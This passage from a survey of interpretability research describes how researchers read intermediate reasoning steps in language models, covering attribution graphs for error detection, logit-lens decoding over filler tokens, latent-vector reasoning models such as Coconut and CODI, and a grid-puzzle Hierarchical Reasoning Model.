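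A sparse method can also be useful for studying reasoning when no single latent represents reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders trained on ordinary web text. They had the model solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems step by step, and drew an attribution graph for the last token of each step. They then summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many latents were active in each layer, how strong their activations were, how densely they were connected and how certain the next-token prediction was. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

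Zhao and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows how classifiers trained on each task performed on all three. It also includes the best of ten other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or its raw activations.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
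|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

When the training and test tasks matched, the graphs gave the best results on all three tasks. Their score was highest on arithmetic and lowest on word problems, the task closest to natural language. If sparse methods failed on exact computation, this order should have been reversed. However, the comparison is uneven because the arithmetic dataset had about 155,000 steps and the word problems had fewer than 9,000. A program also helped check the arithmetic labels, while the word problem labels came only from another language model. The Boolean result is imprecise because only 0.2% of the steps, or about 50 in the test set, were wrong.

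Training the transcoders further on chat conversations changed the three scores by less than two points, so their original training on web text did not obviously lower the scores. However, the researchers did not try training them on mathematical reasoning.

Even the arithmetic classifier would be a poor error detector. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct ones. Since only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, about 97 of every 100 steps it flagged would be correct. Zhao and colleagues also say that the method takes too much computation for practical use, and present it as a way of studying errors.

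The classifier may detect difficult steps rather than faulty ones, since large multiplications could both produce unusual graphs and cause more errors. Its advantage persisted when the researchers grouped the expressions by number of operators, but steps within one expression still differ in difficulty. A stricter test would compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same calculation.

One case study connects an error to a particular latent. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active latent for multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this latent to zero, the model added the remaining 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a latent that was too weak. These two chosen examples show that transcoder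 latents can take part in a step of exact reasoning, but not how often such interventions work.

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. The one trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, below the best other method, although word problems also require arithmetic. Classifiers trained on Boolean expressions did slightly worse than guessing on word problems, as did those trained on word problems and tested on Boolean expressions. Transfer was best from Boolean expressions to arithmetic, two tasks in which the model simplifies a nested expression in a similar layout. Compared with the classifiers trained on a single task and tested on that task, the one trained on all three scored slightly higher on word problems, slightly lower on arithmetic and more than ten points lower on Boolean expressions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different patterns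 of error. The similar layout of the two expression tasks could also explain part of the transfer, and writing the same calculations both as expressions and as word problems would separate the two explanations.

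## Intermediate results in unwritten reasoning

A language model can also work through several steps without writing any of them down, which leaves no chain of thought to search for reasoning latents. In several recent experiments, the plain logit lens recovered most of the intermediate results, even though methods that translate activations into words seem poorly suited to a calculation that never becomes text. By contrast, the tuned lens missed much of what Llama 3 1B retains about long numbers.

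### Calculating over a row of dots

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, have no content but give a model extra positions at which to compute. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models on four kinds of task. The first adds a number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The second adds two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The third asks for a letter in a name that the model has to work out first. The fourth is a chain of equations, such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Starting from 51, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

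Filler improved accuracy on all four:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well, but filler placed before the question did not help.

Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and every dot. When the models added two numerical facts, the first number appeared mostly at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

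Finding a number this way requires knowing which number to look for. The researchers therefore built a decoder that needs no labels or training. It applies the logit lens to the second half of the layers at every filler position and subtracts each token's average probability over all the questions, which removes tokens that always score highly. It then adds up the remaining scores and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model, the judge, reads this list without the question or answer and guesses what the model was computing. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the intermediate values were among the top two tokens, or among the judge's top two guesses.

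| Task and model | Tokens alone | With the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

When Brauer and colleagues replaced both true numbers in the two-fact lists with random ones, the judge still named both true numbers in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2. It could presumably infer them from other tokens, such as 74 from a fragment of the word "tungsten". The judge can't do this with the equations, because their variable names are meaningless. There the lens's tokens alone gave the computed middle value in 82.1% of cases, about as often as they gave a single remembered fact.

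To test whether the models use these intermediate values, the researchers transplanted the filler region from one question to another, copying only its attention keys and values, which later tokens read. In 500 pairs of questions with the same added number but different facts, the first question's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 among the second question's candidate tokens to rank 11, and it became the model's actual answer 13% of the time. For the equations, it rose from rank 236 to 15 and became the answer 6.4% of the time. Complete swaps are rare, perhaps because the model can still read the original question.

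A finer version of the test used pairs of two-fact questions that differed only in the first fact. Transplanting just the 12 positions where that fact was readable with the lens produced 93% of the full effect on rank, while the other 41 positions had little effect.

Brauer and colleagues chose all four tasks because they split cleanly into steps, each with a number or a name. They limit their conclusions to such tasks and to models that are not actively hiding anything.

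### Vectors instead of words

Filler tokens are an accident of how large models work, but some smaller models have been built to reason without words. Normally a model turns its last activation into a token and reads that token back in. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the activation itself back in as the next input, for a fixed number of rounds, usually six. Two common training methods are Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts with written reasoning and replaces the steps with vectors one at a time. CODI trains one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and to produce the same activations just before the answer in both cases.

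Suppose a three-step word problem describes a team that has 4 members and recruits 6 more, after which each member recruits 3 people. The intermediate values are 10 and 30, and the answer is 40. For problems like this, in a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens shows the first intermediate value at the third of the six vectors and the second at the fifth. Researchers checked this by replacing those vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if the other problems had the same intermediate values and fell if they had different ones.

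Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI models on a larger scale and first tested whether the models need their vectors at all. They rarely did on two sets of logic puzzles, where the models nearly always gave the same answer after the researchers removed all the latent reasoning. Models with the same training did as well, or within 0.4 percentage points, when they answered immediately, although earlier researchers had argued that the vectors carry out a parallel search through the puzzle.

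On school arithmetic problems the vectors did matter, so the researchers looked for the expected steps there. One problem is to find the total time for three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2, the highest-scoring token was 30 at one vector, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. A program automates this search by working backwards from the right answer and checking that the numbers in each step appear among the ten highest-scoring tokens of an earlier vector.

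The program found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, when it could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. When it could use only the vectors, the GPT-2 Coconut model still reached 65%, but the other three fell to between 8% and 17%, because their vectors hold the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. The program found solutions borrowed from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five chances each.

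For wrongly answered problems, the share was 24% to 36%. Some of this drop comes from the procedure, because the search starts from the right answer. That answer is always present when the model got the problem right, but it was among the top ten tokens in only about half of the problems the model got wrong. Among wrong answers that could pass this first check, the expected steps were present in somewhere between 43% and 77% of cases. Legibility is still a sign of a correct answer, but a weaker one than the raw shares suggest.

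Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps without knowing the solution. They guessed a calculation that would produce the number read from a vector, changed one of its inputs in the question, and checked whether the number changed as it should. This verified a full solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three attempts, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The method did up to 49 percentage points worse on the Llama version of Coconut.

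### Longer chains

School problems seldom have more than a few steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task whose length they could vary:

new state = old state × next input + 1 (modulo 50)

With two steps there is one intermediate state, and it was readable with the logit lens at all six vectors. With three steps, both intermediate states were readable. From four steps onwards, only the last one or two were readable, even with 31 steps, and giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't change this.

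When the researchers changed the modulus from 50 to a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate state disappeared from the vectors. Their explanation is that steps modulo 50 often erase information about earlier states. For example, if the next input is 10, the old states 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, and the 50 possible states shrink to five. Some information is lost whenever an input shares a factor with 50, as 59% of them do, so a model can often get the answer from the last few steps. Modulo a prime, no step loses information, so the answer depends on the entire history.

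That makes the prime version far more sensitive in Hahn and Rofin's sense, since changing almost any input changes the answer. The readable trace vanished on this more sensitive task, which fits the hypothesis, but the model had also largely failed to learn the task, so there may have been no correct intermediate states to find. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task without multiplication, in which each step looks up the next state in a table. On long problems, the last intermediate state was readable when some tables sent different states to the same next state, but not when every table kept them distinct.

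In their two-step model, the intermediate state was readable at all six vectors but no longer made a difference to the answer by the later ones. When the researchers corrupted an earlier input, restoring the original activations at the first vector recovered about 80% of the answers, but the model did not recover when they restored one of the last vectors instead.

### The same numbers in control models

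Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) turn this warning into a general objection in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained GPT-2 models with Coconut and CODI and added controls. The most informative control follows Coconut's training schedule but has learned pause tokens in place of the activations that Coconut feeds back into the model, so it resembles a model with filler tokens.

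On logic puzzles, the control showed the same supposed signs of a search as Coconut. On arithmetic, the logit lens revealed expected intermediate values more often at the control's pause tokens than at CODI's vectors. Even a model trained only on written reasoning showed some of the same step-by-step pattern when the researchers forced it to pass through extra positions. The table gives accuracy before and after removing the vectors or pause tokens.

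| Model | Logic, with | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The pause-token model had more readable values than CODI but lost only 5 points without its extra positions, while CODI lost 16. The Coconut model with a disturbed training schedule did better at arithmetic without its vectors. So how much a researcher can read at a position doesn't reliably indicate how much the model depends on that position.

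The objection is strongest against claims about what vector reasoning adds. It is weaker against the logit lens, whose readings of the pause tokens may be correct, because a transformer can compute intermediate values at any spare position without feedback, as DeepSeek V3 does over dots. The transplants in the filler experiment are still the better way to test whether a model uses those values. Another way comes from Aswal and colleagues, who found the few directions in each vector to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing those directions reduced accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions did not.

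### A puzzle solver without language

The clearest report of failure concerns the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles on a grid and has never processed language. It keeps two sets of activations, a low-level state that it updates several times per cycle and a high-level state that it updates once per cycle. It refines both over up to 16 rounds. According to its conference abstract, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* will explain "why standard interpretability tools fail to understand HRM".

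*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) covers hard sudokus, 30 × 30 mazes and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. Linear probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a sudoku cell broke a rule, and with up to 96% accuracy whether the model's path through a maze was valid. (The sudoku figure means little without the share of cells that break no rule, because a probe could match that share by always answering "no".) But removing the directions that these probes used did about as little harm as removing random ones.

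SAEs did not help much either. The researchers switched off the 50 latents with the strongest activations and compared the result with switching off 50 at random:

| Task and measure | Strongest 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

Rodrigues and Kang suspected the model's training was responsible, because it uses a shortcut that ignores most of the intermediate rounds. A model trained without the shortcut lost far more accuracy, but the losses for the two sets were again nearly equal, at 29.64 and 29.63 points. They conclude that the computation is spread across the whole state. One reason they suggest is that 512 dimensions have to hold the puzzle, its constraints and the developing solution at once.

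Reconstruction error could instead explain why the columns agree. To switch off a latent, the researchers pass the state through the SAE and put the reconstruction back into the model, then measure the damage against a run with no intervention. Both columns therefore include any reconstruction error. If that error causes most of the damage, the columns will agree whichever latents are off, and the difference of 0.01 points out of nearly 30 suggests this. A run with the SAE in place and every latent left on would settle the question. The ranking is also crude, since a strongly active latent need not be important, and the researchers themselves propose ranking latents by their effect.

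Other standard tools did work. Setting the high-level state to zero throughout lowered accuracy on sudoku cells by 19.3 points. In mazes, replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze, starting at the fourth step, reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, so the low-level state carries the route while the model is working. The model's output layer can also turn the high-level state into a filled-in grid after every round, much as the logit lens does for words. On average, these grids contain fewer errors as the rounds go on. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that a single answer becomes right at one critical step rather than improving evenly. Both findings can be true, because sudden improvements at different steps produce a smooth average.

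SAEs have also given a more useful picture of a closely related model, the Tiny Recursive Model. According to *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, the model's latents show that it forms a hypothesis about a sudoku early and then settles into a nearly periodic pattern that mostly stabilises the solution. This makes it hard to blame exact computation for the failures in the larger model. None of these experiments includes a language task for comparison, and a network that only processes grids could hardly be tested on one.

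### What makes a value readable

The most obvious thing the successes have in common is that the value has a name in the vocabulary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could run their verification only on problems in which every number was a single token. Names of several tokens are harder to recover, but Brauer and colleagues identified cities and elements from fragments, sometimes in Chinese. Operations are harder to read, and the vectors in Coconut and CODI models rarely contain a readable plus or times sign, so a researcher who sees 30, 40 and 70 has to infer the addition.

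The format also seems to come from training on written steps. When Liang and Pan stopped matching the activations of the two modes in their CODI models, the last intermediate states stayed readable, but the readable states disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write out its steps. Coconut learns from written solutions too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned to reason in vectors from the start, without written solutions, might be much less legible. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are counterexamples because nobody trained them to calculate over dots, but only partial ones because they had learned from enormous amounts of text and their dots pass through the same layers as words.

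### Descriptions in sentences

A natural language autoencoder avoids the single-token limit by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. One language model writes the description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from it alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In principle, a description could express an operation or a plan.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) included one test on mathematics in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They had Qwen3 8B answer competition problems immediately, with just a number, and described its activation at the last token before the answer. A judge decided whether the description mentioned a technique plausible for the problem, such as "using Vieta's formula". The resulting score rose steeply in the first 100 rounds of training and then declined up to round 500, although the reconstructions kept improving.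 Bazzani and Mossing suggest that mentioning the technique improves the reconstruction too little to justify the words it takes up. The score for guessing when a passage of old prose was written fell in the same way, so the decline isn't specific to mathematics.

A description can name a plausible technique just by recognising the type of problem. In a stricter test on 123 easy competition problems, an open autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B gave at least a hint of relevant working before 76% of the model's correct answers, but something like a coherent chain of steps before only 16%. The autoencoder did worst on numbers. When researchers varied the price in a single problem about cans of soup, its reconstructions were further from the true activations than a fixed average would have been. Given ten tries and only the text of the competition problems, another language model could also invent descriptions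 that reconstructed the activations as well as the real ones did. A description that names the right formula may therefore be a good guess from the question that leaves out the calculation.
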